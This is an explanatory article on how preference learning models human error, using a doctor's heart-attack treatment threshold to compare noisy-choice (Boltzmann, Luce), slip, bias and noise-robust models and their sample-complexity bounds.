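# Models of Human Suboptimality in Preference Learning: Noisy Choice, Restricted Choice, Bounded Excess Risk and Surrogate Losses

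## Inferring what people value from imperfect decisions

Preference learning is the task of inferring what a person values from what the person does. The result is usually a reward function, which gives each outcome or course of action a number, higher where the person values it more. A loss function is the same with the sign reversed. Economists and psychologists study a related idea called revealed preference. Machine learning researchers took up preference learning because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of a language model that should always speak politely, where a hand-written reward tends to leave some unintended way to score well. AI developers therefore often train a reward model on human comparisons, as *From Observation to Intervention* (2026)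 describes.

The evidence comes in three main kinds. Observed decisions are choices people make in their everyday life and work, such as a doctor's decisions about whom to treat. A demonstration is a sequence of actions a person takes to carry out a task, such as parking a car. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In a comparison, a person sees two options and picks the one they think is better.

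*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two options the researcher presented. In a demonstration, it is everything the person could have done, which the researcher has to guess, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. However, if the person chose well, a demonstration rules out more reward functions, because it shows that one course of action beats all its alternatives, while a comparison shows only that one option beats one other.

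### Why the observer needs a model of error

What a choice reveals about a person's values depends on whether they chose well. An observer sees behaviour, not values, and has to infer the values by assuming how they produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest behavioural model is that people do whatever is best by their own values, and it fails in ordinary cases.

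Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of behaviour that could be a competent pursuit of one goal or a poor pursuit of another. Someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this will conclude that they wanted a walk, when they wanted a drink. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or like its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last day. She may care very little about the paper, or she may care a great deal and procrastinate.

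Christiano argues that even a very accurate model of behaviour is not enough to infer what a person values. A model that predicts a person perfectly also predicts the person's mistakes, so a system that acts on it will mimic the person and do no better. To improve on the person, the system needs an account of those mistakes, so that it can separate them from the behaviour worth keeping. Christiano accepts that a crude account has sufficed so far for narrow tasks, where people behave rationally enough, but he doubts that it will serve for running a company or designing a city. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a more recent paper on training language models from human feedback, likewise treats an accurate model of the human decision process, including its biases, as critical for learning rewards.

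Whether an error is random or systematic matters more than its size. Random errors go in both directions and average out with enough observations. Systematic errors recur in the same direction; a chronic procrastinator, for example, often starts late and hardly ever starts too early. If an observer has ruled out procrastination, further observations of the procrastinator will not correct the observer's mistake.

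A person's values are identifiable, under a given model of the person, if unlimited data would single them out. If several candidates would remain however much data the observer collected, the values are only partially identified. *From Observation to Intervention* points out that bias can prevent full identification, because a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to separate values from errors.

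Competent behaviour does not guarantee that preferences can be identified either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, one whose average shortfall from the best available behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can work out only which action the learner prefers in each state, not how it ranks the inferior actions, because its mistakes need not reflect that ranking. Someone who makes bad mistakes less often than mild ones, in a suitably graded way, reveals more about their preferences. Not knowing what form the errors take is therefore a bigger obstacle for the observer than the amount of error.

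### A doctor and a possible heart attack

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse inverse decision theory (IDT), a setting simple enough for exact answers. IDT infers a person's loss function from yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. One decision doesn't affect the next, which removes the planning problems that complicate IRL. The name comes from earlier work by Davies and by Swartz and colleagues on doctors who decide about treatment from a few test results.

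The running example is a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor sees an observation x, made up of the patient's records and test results. The variable Y is 1 if the patient is having a heart attack and 0 if not. The posterior probability q(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given x. The analysis assumes that the doctor and the observer both know the statistics needed to compute it.

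Four outcomes are possible, and each has a loss for the doctor. The letters below stand for general values, and the numbers in brackets are made-up examples.

| | No heart attack | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor does not treat | C₀₀ (0) | C₀₁ (30) |
| Doctor treats | C₁₀ (3) | C₁₁ (3) |

For the decision, only two differences among these four numbers matter. A patient without a heart attack costs at least C₀₀ whatever the doctor does, and needless treatment adds C₁₀ − C₀₀. A patient with a heart attack costs at least C₁₁, and failing to treat adds C₀₁ − C₁₁. Dividing both additions by their sum makes them add up to one, which leaves a single number, the loss parameter:

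c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ − C₀₀ + C₀₁ − C₁₁)

Treating a healthy patient (a false positive) now has a loss of c, missing a heart attack (a false negative) has a loss of 1 − c, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. With the numbers in the table, c = 3/(3 + 27) = 0.1, so this doctor regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the right decision always has a lower loss than the wrong one, so c is strictly between 0 and 1.

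Reducing the four-entry table to c loses nothing relevant to the choice. The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss, averaged over patients. Laidlaw and Russell show that the risk under the table equals a constant multiple of the risk under c, plus another constant, with the same two constants for every rule. The multiple is 30 in the example. Both versions therefore rank all rules identically. No one could recover the four original numbers from a record of decisions, because two doctors with very different tables but the same c would treat the same patients.

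### Treat if q is at least c

Suppose that the patient in front of the doctor has heart-attack probability q. If the doctor treats, the loss is c in the event that the patient is healthy, so the expected loss is c(1 − q). If the doctor does not treat, the loss is 1 − c in the event of a heart attack, and the expected loss is (1 − c)q. Subtracting the first from the second gives

(1 − c)q − c(1 − q) = q − cq − c + cq = q − c.

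Treating lowers the expected loss by q − c compared with not treating, so the optimal rule is to treat if q ≥ c, though both choices are equally good when q = c. For the doctor with c = 0.1 and a patient with q = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.07 with treatment and 0.27 without it, a difference of 0.2.

The same identity gives the excess risk of a decision rule, which is its risk minus that of the best possible rule. Each departure from the optimal rule adds |q − c| to the expected loss, so the excess risk is the average of |q − c| over all patients, counting zero for those whom the doctor handles optimally. If patients with q = 0.3 make up 5% of arrivals, and our doctor wrongly sends them all home but handles everyone else optimally, the excess risk is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A wrong decision about a patient whose q is very near c adds almost nothing to the excess risk.

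This rule appeared in medicine long before IDT. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) state that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This threshold equals c when B = C₀₁ − C₁₁ and H = C₁₀ − C₀₀. In machine learning, Elkan (2001) applies the same principle to classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: a classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected cost.

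Thresholds in emergency medicine can be low. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* uses Pauker and Kassirer's approach to set a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. This threshold applies to further testing, not treatment.

### Reading c off the decisions

In IDT, an observer infers c from the decisions, which is the reverse of decision theory. If a doctor treats a patient whose risk is q, then c ≤ q, and if the doctor declines to treat, then c > q. The observer sorts the patients by q and finds where the decisions switch. If the riskiest untreated patient had q = 0.09 and the least risky treated patient had q = 0.12, then c could be any value above 0.09 and up to 0.12.

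How many decisions this takes depends on how many patients fall near the threshold. Let ε be the error that the observer will tolerate in the estimate of c, and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Let p_c be a number such that at least a share p_c × ε of patients have q within ε above c, and at least the same share within ε below; roughly, p_c is the density of patients around the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who picks any value consistent with the record will be within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions m satisfies

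m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε),

where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof considers two bands of patients, one just above c, whom the doctor treats, and one just below, whom the doctor does not. If the sample contains a patient from each band, the estimate lies between these two patients and is good enough. The chance that all m patients miss a given band is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is at most e^(−m p_c ε). At the stated m this is no more than δ/2, so the chance of missing at least one of the two bands is at most δ.

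With ε = δ = 0.05, 74 decisions suffice if q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, since then p_c = 1 and one patient in twenty falls in each band. If most patients are clear cases and p_c is only 0.1, one patient in two hundred falls in each band and the number rises to 738. When c is small, an error of 0.05 makes a large difference to the implied preferences. For the doctor with c = 0.1, an estimate within 0.05 could imply that a missed heart attack is anywhere from about six to nineteen times as bad as a needless treatment. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes 369 decisions when p_c = 1.

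Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor. They construct a case with two possible doctors, one with c = ½ − ε and the other with c = ½ + ε, who disagree only about patients whose q lies between those values. Until such a patient appears, the two doctors' records are identical and the observer can only guess between them. With fewer than log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) decisions, every method therefore fails on some problem with probability greater than δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, that means 5 decisions or fewer when p_c = 1, and 57 or fewer when p_c = 0.1. The gap between 5 and the upper bound of 74 is wide, but both bounds grow in the same proportion as the density p_c falls or the required precision rises.

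If the density falls to zero, even flawless decisions may reveal nothing about c. Suppose a flawless doctor sees only clear cases, so that q is always 0 or 1. This doctor treats everyone with a heart attack and nobody else, whether c is 0.01 or 0.99, because 0 lies below both values and 1 above both. The decisions show only that c is more than 0 and at most 1, which the observer already knew. Laidlaw and Russell state that without uncertainty in the decisions, any method will, for some value of c, be wrong by at least ε (for any ε below ¼) at least half the time, no matter how many decisions it has seen.

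Another example is quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, so we can't learn from that decision how an official weighs freedom of movement against public health. If the traveller had some symptoms and no test result, officials would decide differently depending on how they weigh the two. The method therefore depends on uncertainty to infer preferences.

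### When the doctor is not flawless

So far we have assumed that the doctor never makes a mistake. If the doctor treats one patient at q = 0.2 and leaves another untreated at q = 0.4, no threshold is consistent with both decisions, and real records contain many such pairs.

*What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a rare example of inferring a threshold from practice. The study examined drug treatment to prevent blood clots among 41,036 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals. Among doctors who used the hospitals' risk calculator, the share of patients treated rose smoothly with the predicted risk, without the sudden jump that a single optimal doctor would produce. Mittman and colleagues therefore took the risk at which half the patients received treatment, 0.55%, as the implied threshold. When they asked 214 doctors what risk they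 would call high, the median answer was 5%. If c is 5%, leaving a patient untreated who goes on to have a clot is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment; if c is 0.55%, it is about 180 times as bad.

It is unclear whether the doctors' survey answers or their treatment decisions better reflect what they value. The survey answers seem unreliable. A second question, about how many patients a doctor would treat to prevent one clot, gave nearly the same median threshold, but individual doctors' answers to the two questions showed no correlation. The treatment decisions may partly reflect the calculator's threshold, since it labelled patients as high-risk from 0.75% upwards. Doctors who did not use the calculator treated 76% of their patients, compared with 48% among those who did. Taking the halfway point as the doctors' threshold also assumes a model of error in which departures above and below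 the threshold balance out.

That supposition sharply separates random from systematic error. If the emergency room doctor with c = 0.1 overestimates q as often as they underestimate it, the halfway point stays at about 0.1, and an observer who sees enough decisions will find it. If the doctor instead reads every probability as half its true value, they treat when q/2 ≥ 0.1, that is, when q ≥ 0.2. Their decisions switch at 0.2 without any noise, and the observer becomes increasingly confident that the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment, when the doctor actually considers it nine times as bad. A second doctor with accurate estimates and c = 0.2 would treat exactly the same patients, so no number of further decisions can distinguish the two, though asking about their probability estimates might.

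Misjudged probabilities are a realistic worry. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that doctors predict individual patients' risks inaccurately and that their intuitive thresholds do not match the ones they act on. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds calculated from expected utility have generally seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice, and they discuss several possible reasons. People may violate expected utility theory, but the discrepancy may also come from the analysis. Analysts may have misapplied the model by counting the same outcome in both the probability of disease and its cost, or the model may have left out how much weight the decision maker gives to harms relative to benefits.

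Laidlaw and Russell add that when the right answer is plain, a doctor can err only at random or by getting that kind of case wrong every time. Neither is a believable account of how someone would handle obvious heart attacks. In uncertain cases, a doctor can also err in subtler ways, such as ignoring one test or giving another too much weight.

Five models give different accounts of how c leads to an imperfect decision. In the noisy-choice model, the doctor is more likely to choose the option with the lower expected loss, and increasingly so as the gap |q − c| widens. In a restricted-choice model, the doctor picks the best rule from a limited set, such as the rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, under certain conditions, an observer can still recover c exactly in this model. Models of bounded excess risk allow any kind of error, provided the doctor's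 risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by no more than a fixed amount. In the surrogate-loss model, the doctor minimises an easier objective instead of the loss that matters. Finally, an observer can model a specific bias, such as a habit of halving every probability.

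## People as noisy choosers: the Shepard-Luce rule and Boltzmann rationality

Most methods of preference learning assume that people choose well but with random noise. In the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment.

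The main advantage of a noise model is that it can handle records that no single threshold fits. It gives every record some probability under every value of c, so the observer can look for the c that makes the record most probable. One odd decision shifts the estimate a little without ruling out any value. The model also makes serious errors rarer than minor ones, which is plausible for most people most of the time. It has a long history outside AI. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention its use in explaining how people bet and where they look when they see an advert.

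### Luce's choice axiom and the ratio rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in 1959. Let C be the full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. The axiom states that

P_S(i) = P_C(i) / (sum of P_C(j) over all j in S),

where P_S(i) is the probability of choosing option i when only the options in S are available. In other words, removing some options leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

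Suppose a doctor seeing a certain kind of patient treats 60% of the time, keeps the patient for observation 30% of the time, and sends the patient home 10% of the time. One night the observation ward is full. According to the axiom, the doctor will now treat with probability 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and send the patient home with probability 14%. The odds of treating versus sending home are 6 to 1 whether or not observation is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

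The ratio rule follows in one step. Give each option a strength v_i equal to P_C(i). The axiom then becomes

P_S(i) = v_i / (sum of v_j over all j in S),

so the probability of each option is proportional to its strength. Conversely, any set of positive strengths produces choices that satisfy the axiom. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that the choice probabilities determine the strengths up to multiplication by a constant, since only ratios of strengths affect anyone's choices.

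Experimenters can test the rule on pairs of options. If the doctor chooses treatment over observation at odds of 2 to 1, and observation over sending the patient home at odds of 3 to 1, then under the rule the odds of choosing treatment over sending the patient home must be 6 to 1, which noisy choice alone does not require.

Roger Shepard had used the same ratio form in 1957 for a different purpose, to predict how often people mistake one stimulus for another. In his model, when stimulus i appears, the probability that a person gives the response for stimulus j is proportional to a strength that falls exponentially with the psychological distance between i and j. The general rule is therefore called the Shepard-Luce rule.

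### From strengths to rewards

Boltzmann rationality sets each strength to exp(β × reward):

P(i) = exp(β r_i) / (sum of exp(β r_j) over all available options).

When β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the option with the highest reward. This substitution restricts the strengths only because r_i must be the reward the person expects from the option. Without that requirement, it would allow any positive strengths, because every positive number is the exponential of some number. For the doctor, r_i is minus the expected loss, which depends on q and c, so the formula links the doctor's error rates for patients with different risks.

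With two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r_A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that passes through ½ at z = 0. This is the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparison, and AI developers commonly derive the training loss for reward models from it. As a model of people, it assumes that someone comparing two answers from a chatbot picks the better one more reliably the further apart they are in quality.

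The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward difference. A person with β = 4 behaves like someone with β = 2 and rewards twice as large, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is more careful or cares more about everything. The observer has to fix the scale of the rewards before interpreting β. In the doctor's case, writing the two costs as c and 1 − c fixes the scale, because they then add up to one.

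### Other routes to the same formula

Luce's axiom is a claim about choice probabilities and does not explain what produces them. The same formula also follows from three other arguments with different assumptions, which is a large part of its appeal.

In a random-utility model, a person always picks the option that seems best, but how good each option seems varies from one occasion to the next. Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. Option i has the value u_i + X_i, where u_i is fixed and X_i is a fresh random draw. Thurstone tentatively assumed that the draws were normally distributed. Holman and Marley later showed that the ratio rule results if the draws are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random values.

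Yellott's proof treats the choice as a comparison of random waiting times. A Gumbel draw X_i is minus the logarithm of a waiting time Y_i that has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Setting v_i = exp(u_i) gives u_i + X_i = log(v_i/Y_i), so the option with the highest value is the one with the smallest Y_i/v_i. This ratio is the waiting time for an alarm that rings at an average rate of v_i. The person in effect chooses the option whose alarm rings first, and the probability that alarm i rings first is v_i divided by the sum of all the rates.

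The economist Daniel McFadden, whose 1974 work brought this model into the study of consumer choice, and Yellott independently proved versions of the converse, that only Gumbel noise gives the ratio rule for choice sets of every size. Yellott's 1977 paper showed that choices among two and three options are enough to single out the Gumbel distribution. If people only compare two options, some other distributions fit equally well, and normal noise is almost impossible to distinguish from Gumbel noise. Pairwise comparisons are therefore weak evidence that the noise is Gumbel.

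Economists often interpret X_i as everything the chooser knows and the observer does not. Under that interpretation, a doctor with c = 0.1 who sends home a patient at q = 0.4 may have noticed something about the patient that is missing from the records, and so made no mistake. The formula is the same whether X_i represents error or private knowledge, but if it represents private knowledge, a system designed to correct such decisions would make them worse.

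The maximum-entropy argument concerns the observer's ignorance. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose the observer knows the average reward that a person achieves and wants to assume nothing else. The principle is to adopt the most spread-out distribution with that average. Finding it means maximising

−Σ p_i log p_i + β Σ p_i r_i

over probabilities that sum to one, where β is the multiplier that enforces the known average. Setting the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero gives log p_i = β r_i + a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. Ziebart and colleagues introduced IRL based on this principle in 2008.

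The maximum entropy argument adds nothing for a single patient and two options, because the average reward already determines the probability of treatment. It matters when the observer knows only the doctor's average loss over many patients with different risks. Maximum entropy then assigns the same β to every patient, which fixes how the doctor's error rate depends on the stakes. This relation comes from the observer's lack of other information, not from any fact about the doctor. An observer who knew something more about the doctor's errors would have to add it as a further constraint and would get a different formula.

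The third argument is about the effort of deciding. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with a person who has some initial tendency p⁰_i to choose each option and who must spend resources to move away from it. They assume that the cost of narrowing down to an outcome depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable outcomes cost more. Only a multiple of −log p meets all three conditions. The person then maximises expected reward minus the cost of the change,

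Σ p_i r_i − (1/β) Σ p_i log(p_i / p⁰_i),

and the solution is p_i proportional to p⁰_i × exp(β r_i). A high β means that deliberation is cheap. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) connects this argument to the previous one by treating the divergence as a generalisation of entropy to cases where there is prior information.

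Of the three, this argument comes closest to explaining why people err, and it gives the ordinary Boltzmann formula only if the person starts out indifferent between the options. Suppose that an emergency doctor, acting on habit alone, would treat 60% of patients. With β = 4, this habit has the same effect on the doctor's decisions as lowering c by log(0.6/0.4)/4, which is about 0.1. A doctor with this habit and c = 0.3 therefore chooses with the same probabilities as a doctor with no habit and c of about 0.2. An observer who leaves out the habit will mistake its effect for a difference in the doctor's values.

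### What obvious cases reveal under this model

Treating a patient lowers the expected loss by q − c, so the two-option formula gives

P(treat) = σ(β(q − c)).

A doctor with β = 4 and c = 0.3 regards a missed heart attack as a little more than twice as bad as a needless treatment. At q = 0.3, the doctor treats half the time. If a patient is certainly having a heart attack (q = 1), the doctor treats with probability σ(2.8), or 94%. If a patient is certainly healthy (q = 0), the probability is σ(−1.2), or 23%.

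These two rates are enough to recover both β and c. Write logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of σ. Then

logit(P(treat) at q = 1) = β(1 − c) = 2.8
logit(P(treat) at q = 0) = −βc = −1.2.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives β = 4, and dividing 1.2 by 4 gives c = 0.3. An observer with 100 patients of each kind would estimate c with a standard error of about 0.05.

Obvious cases reveal c here only because the doctor makes errors. Laidlaw and Russell proved that a flawless doctor's obvious cases reveal nothing about c. The noisy doctor misses 6% of certain heart attacks and needlessly treats 23% of healthy patients. In the model, these rates differ because of the doctor's values, which assign a loss of 0.7 to missing a heart attack and 0.3 to a needless treatment. As the doctor becomes more reliable, the errors that reveal c become rarer. At β = 20, with the same c, the doctor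 would needlessly treat about one healthy patient in 400 and miss about one certain heart attack in 1.2 million, so the observer would wait a very long time to see enough errors to compare.

We can therefore learn more from the same data with the noise model than with any model in which obvious cases are uninformative. This is a strong reason to use it when learning values from ordinary behaviour, where most decisions are easy. But the inference is only as reliable as the assumption that errors become rarer as the stakes rise, at exactly the rate given by the logistic function.

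### A doctor who slips

Suppose instead that the doctor follows the threshold rule but makes the wrong choice for a random 5% of patients, regardless of the stakes, by misreading a chart or ticking the wrong box. This doctor treats 95% of patients who are certainly having a heart attack and 5% of patients who are certainly healthy. The logits of these two rates are 2.94 and −2.94, so the calculation gives β = 5.9 and c = 0.5.

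It gives c = 0.5 for every such doctor, whatever their true c. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment appears to consider them equally bad, and so does a doctor with the opposite priorities. More records of obvious cases only make the observer surer of the wrong answer. The result is just as arbitrary if the slip rates differ for reasons unrelated to values. Suppose a nurse double-checks every patient with an abnormal heart trace, so that the doctor misses 2% of obvious heart attacks but needlessly treats 10% of healthy patients. The observer will then compute c = 0.36 because of the hospital's procedures, whatever the doctor's values.

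Slips of this kind can arise even in the theory that Ortega and Braun use to justify the formula. To illustrate limited resources, they describe a person who draws options at random, keeps the best one so far, and stops when time runs out. They treat the number of draws as the counterpart of β, and prove that the choice probabilities approach an exponential formula as the number of draws grows. This is weaker support than it seems, because both sets of probabilities concentrate on the best option as draws increase, and so would converge anyway. With few draws they can differ a great deal. If there are two options and each draw is equally likely to produce either, four draws will miss the better one with probability 1/2⁴, about 6%, however much better it is. The two-rate calculation would again give c = 0.5 for this person.

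An observer can allow for slips by adding a slip rate ε, so that P(treat) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(β(q − c)). Two rates cannot determine the three unknowns, but adding data on uncertain patients can. If the slipping doctor has c = 0.1, they treat 95% of patients at q = 0.2, whereas the two-parameter curve with β = 5.9 and c = 0.5 predicts 15%. An observer who has records of only the obvious cases cannot detect this mismatch, because the two-parameter curve passes exactly through both rates.

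Systematic errors can be harder to detect. Suppose a noisy doctor reads every probability as half its true value. The doctor then treats with probability σ(β(q/2 − c)) = σ((β/2)(q − 2c)). If this doctor has β = 8 and c = 0.1, they are exactly as likely to treat any given patient as an accurate doctor with β = 4 and c = 0.2. The noise model therefore fits the first doctor's decisions perfectly but gives the wrong values, with c doubled and β halved. One of Laidlaw and Russell's objections to noise models is that they cannot handle systematically suboptimal people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same criticism, citing framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudgement of high and low probabilities.

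### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised a different objection in 1960, soon after Luce published the axiom. *Debreu's choice model* gives the example in its now familiar form. A traveller can go by car or by blue bus. If the operator adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one, the traveller should be as likely as before to take the car, and the two buses should split the old probability of taking the bus. Luce's axiom rules this out because it requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay the same. If the traveller was equally likely to take either, each of the three options now gets one third, so the probability of driving falls from ½ to ⅓.

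This matters for inferring values because the observer has to decide what counts as an option. Suppose the hospital stocks two interchangeable drugs for heart attacks, and the doctor (again with β = 4 and c = 0.3) first decides whether to treat and then takes whichever drug is nearer. An observer who lists three options, drug A, drug B and no treatment, will expect the doctor to treat at twice the odds that the two-option formula gives. Because the doctor treats less often than that, the observer will conclude that the doctor is reluctant to treat and will estimate c at 0.3 + log(2)/4, or about 0.47. Such duplicates are common in sequential tasks, where many courses of action are nearly the same.

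Yellott shows that a close relative of this property can look reasonable. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and is then offered k identical copies of each. The probability of choosing coffee should not change, and under Luce's axiom it does not. Yellott proves that, among models with independent noise of the kind described above, only Gumbel noise has this property for every k. The problem arises when only one option is duplicated, as in Debreu's example.

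The problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options. Replacing the Gumbel distribution with a normal one doesn't help, because three equally good options with independent normal noise are also each chosen one third of the time, by symmetry. The model leaves out the fact that whatever makes the blue bus seem attractive this morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, makes the red bus equally attractive. Both standard fixes allow the noise of similar options to be correlated.

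The probit model uses normal noise and lets the analyst specify how strongly the noise is correlated between each pair of options. If the correlation between the two buses is close to one, the probability of taking the car stays near ½. The correlations have to differ between pairs, because Yellott shows that a correlation common to all the options leaves every choice probability unchanged. The nested logit model keeps a convenient formula by sorting the options into groups. The two buses count as 2^λ options, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is Luce's rule, and the traveller takes a bus two thirds of the time. That share falls to 59% at λ = 0.5 and approaches one half as λ approaches 0, where the buses count as one option.

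Ortega and Braun reply that, in their formula, adding an option may change the initial tendencies p⁰ as well as β. If the two buses split the initial weight that the blue bus used to have, the car keeps its probability. Like nested logit and probit, this works only if someone specifies which options resemble each other. Luce's rule doesn't use that information, which makes it easy to apply but inaccurate when similarity matters.

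Similarity can also affect choices between two options, where Debreu's example does not arise. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) argues that Luce's model and several others ignore how different the options are. Under the Boltzmann formula, if a person chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 70% of the time (in fact 84%), because the log-odds add up. The paper's model allows for a class of observed choices that violate such strong consistency but satisfy a more moderate form.

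Debreu's objection doesn't affect the doctor's yes-or-no decision, as long as there really are only two options. It does affect the extension to decisions with more options. Laidlaw and Russell analyze only two-option decisions and suggest that their analysis extends to larger sets, because a choice among many options reduces to choices between pairs. They state that this reduction assumes IIA.

### Assuming less about the noise

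Since so much depends on the exact shape of the noise, an observer might prefer to assume less about it. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) do this for investors in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, an investor repeatedly chooses between two portfolios, and the choices are used to infer which risk measure, from a fixed list of candidates, the investor cares about. They assume only that the investor picks the portfolio they prefer with a probability of at least P̄, a number above ½. The probability can vary from question to question and need not rise with the stakes.

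The method gives each candidate a score. When the investor makes a choice, every candidate that would recommend that choice gains the same amount relative to every candidate that would not, however large or small the difference between the portfolios. If two candidates recommend the same portfolio, their relative scores stay the same. If they disagree and one of them is correct, the correct one gains on average, because the investor chooses the portfolio it recommends more than half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, the correct candidate's share of the total score approaches one.

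This approach avoids the false answer of 0.5 for the doctor when the candidates are a list of possible values of c. Every candidate implies treating a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sending home one who is certainly healthy, so these obvious cases don't affect the scores. The observer instead recovers the slipping doctor's true c from the uncertain patients, for whom the candidates imply different decisions. However, if a doctor's errors do follow the Boltzmann formula, the observer loses the information about that doctor that the obvious cases would have provided.

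Liu and colleagues describe the Boltzmann model as a special case of theirs, which is true because their list of questions is finite and contains no ties. But some real patients will have q very close to c, and a Boltzmann doctor decides those cases almost by coin toss, so no lower bound above ½ on the probability of a correct choice can hold for every patient.

The evidence for the method so far comes from simulated investors. In those tests it identified the correct risk measure after roughly 100 questions, even when the simulated investor chose the preferred portfolio only 60% of the time. When the true risk measure was missing from the list, the method settled on a similar one. The mathematical guarantee is far weaker. With the settings from the simulations (19 candidates, mostly adaptive questions) and an investor who is right 90% of the time, the bound for 95% confidence rules nothing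 out until the investor has answered about 200 billion questions. The proof counts only the small share of questions that the method picks at random, so it greatly understates how fast the method learns.

The assumption also still covers only random error. If a doctor with c = 0.1 halves every probability, he or she will never choose the preferred option for patients between q = 0.1 and q = 0.2. The chance of choosing it there is below the ½ threshold, and the scores will converge on c = 0.2.

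## What the noise applies to: trajectories, regret and similar options

The doctor's decision to treat is a single choice, so the noise can only apply to that choice. In a task with many steps, "noisily optimal" is ambiguous. A taxi driver crossing a city might make a noisy choice at every junction, or one noisy choice among complete routes. The two assumptions predict different behaviour from the same reward, so observers who make different assumptions can infer different rewards from the same driving.

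At each step, the person is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to another state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of these steps. V*(s) is the highest total reward the person can expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the highest they can expect if they first take action a. The two are equal when a is the best action in s.

### Noise in each action, or over whole trajectories

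If the noise applies to each action, the person chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)). If it applies to whole trajectories, the person follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward). For tasks without chance events, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derived the trajectory model from the principle of maximum entropy.

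Suppose the doctor first decides whether to send a patient home or keep them in hospital, then assigns each patient who stays to ward A or ward B. All three courses have the same total reward. If the noise applies to each action, the doctor sends half the patients home and a quarter to each ward. If it applies to whole trajectories, a third of the patients go home and a third go to each ward, so two thirds stay in hospital.

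If half the patients in the records went home, an observer who assumes noise in each action will conclude that the doctor is indifferent between the three options. An observer who assumes noise over trajectories will conclude that the doctor values sending a patient home more than either ward, by log(2)/β, because the doctor sent as many patients home as to the two wards combined.

Ziebart and colleagues use three equally good routes with the same structure to criticise noise in each action. Under that model, a route competes only with the alternatives at each junction, so routes with the same reward can have different probabilities, and the best route may not be the most probable. For example, if both wards are better than home by 0.5 and β = 1, a doctor with noise in each action sends 38% of patients home and 31% to each ward. With noise over trajectories, the doctor sends 23% home and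 38% to each ward.

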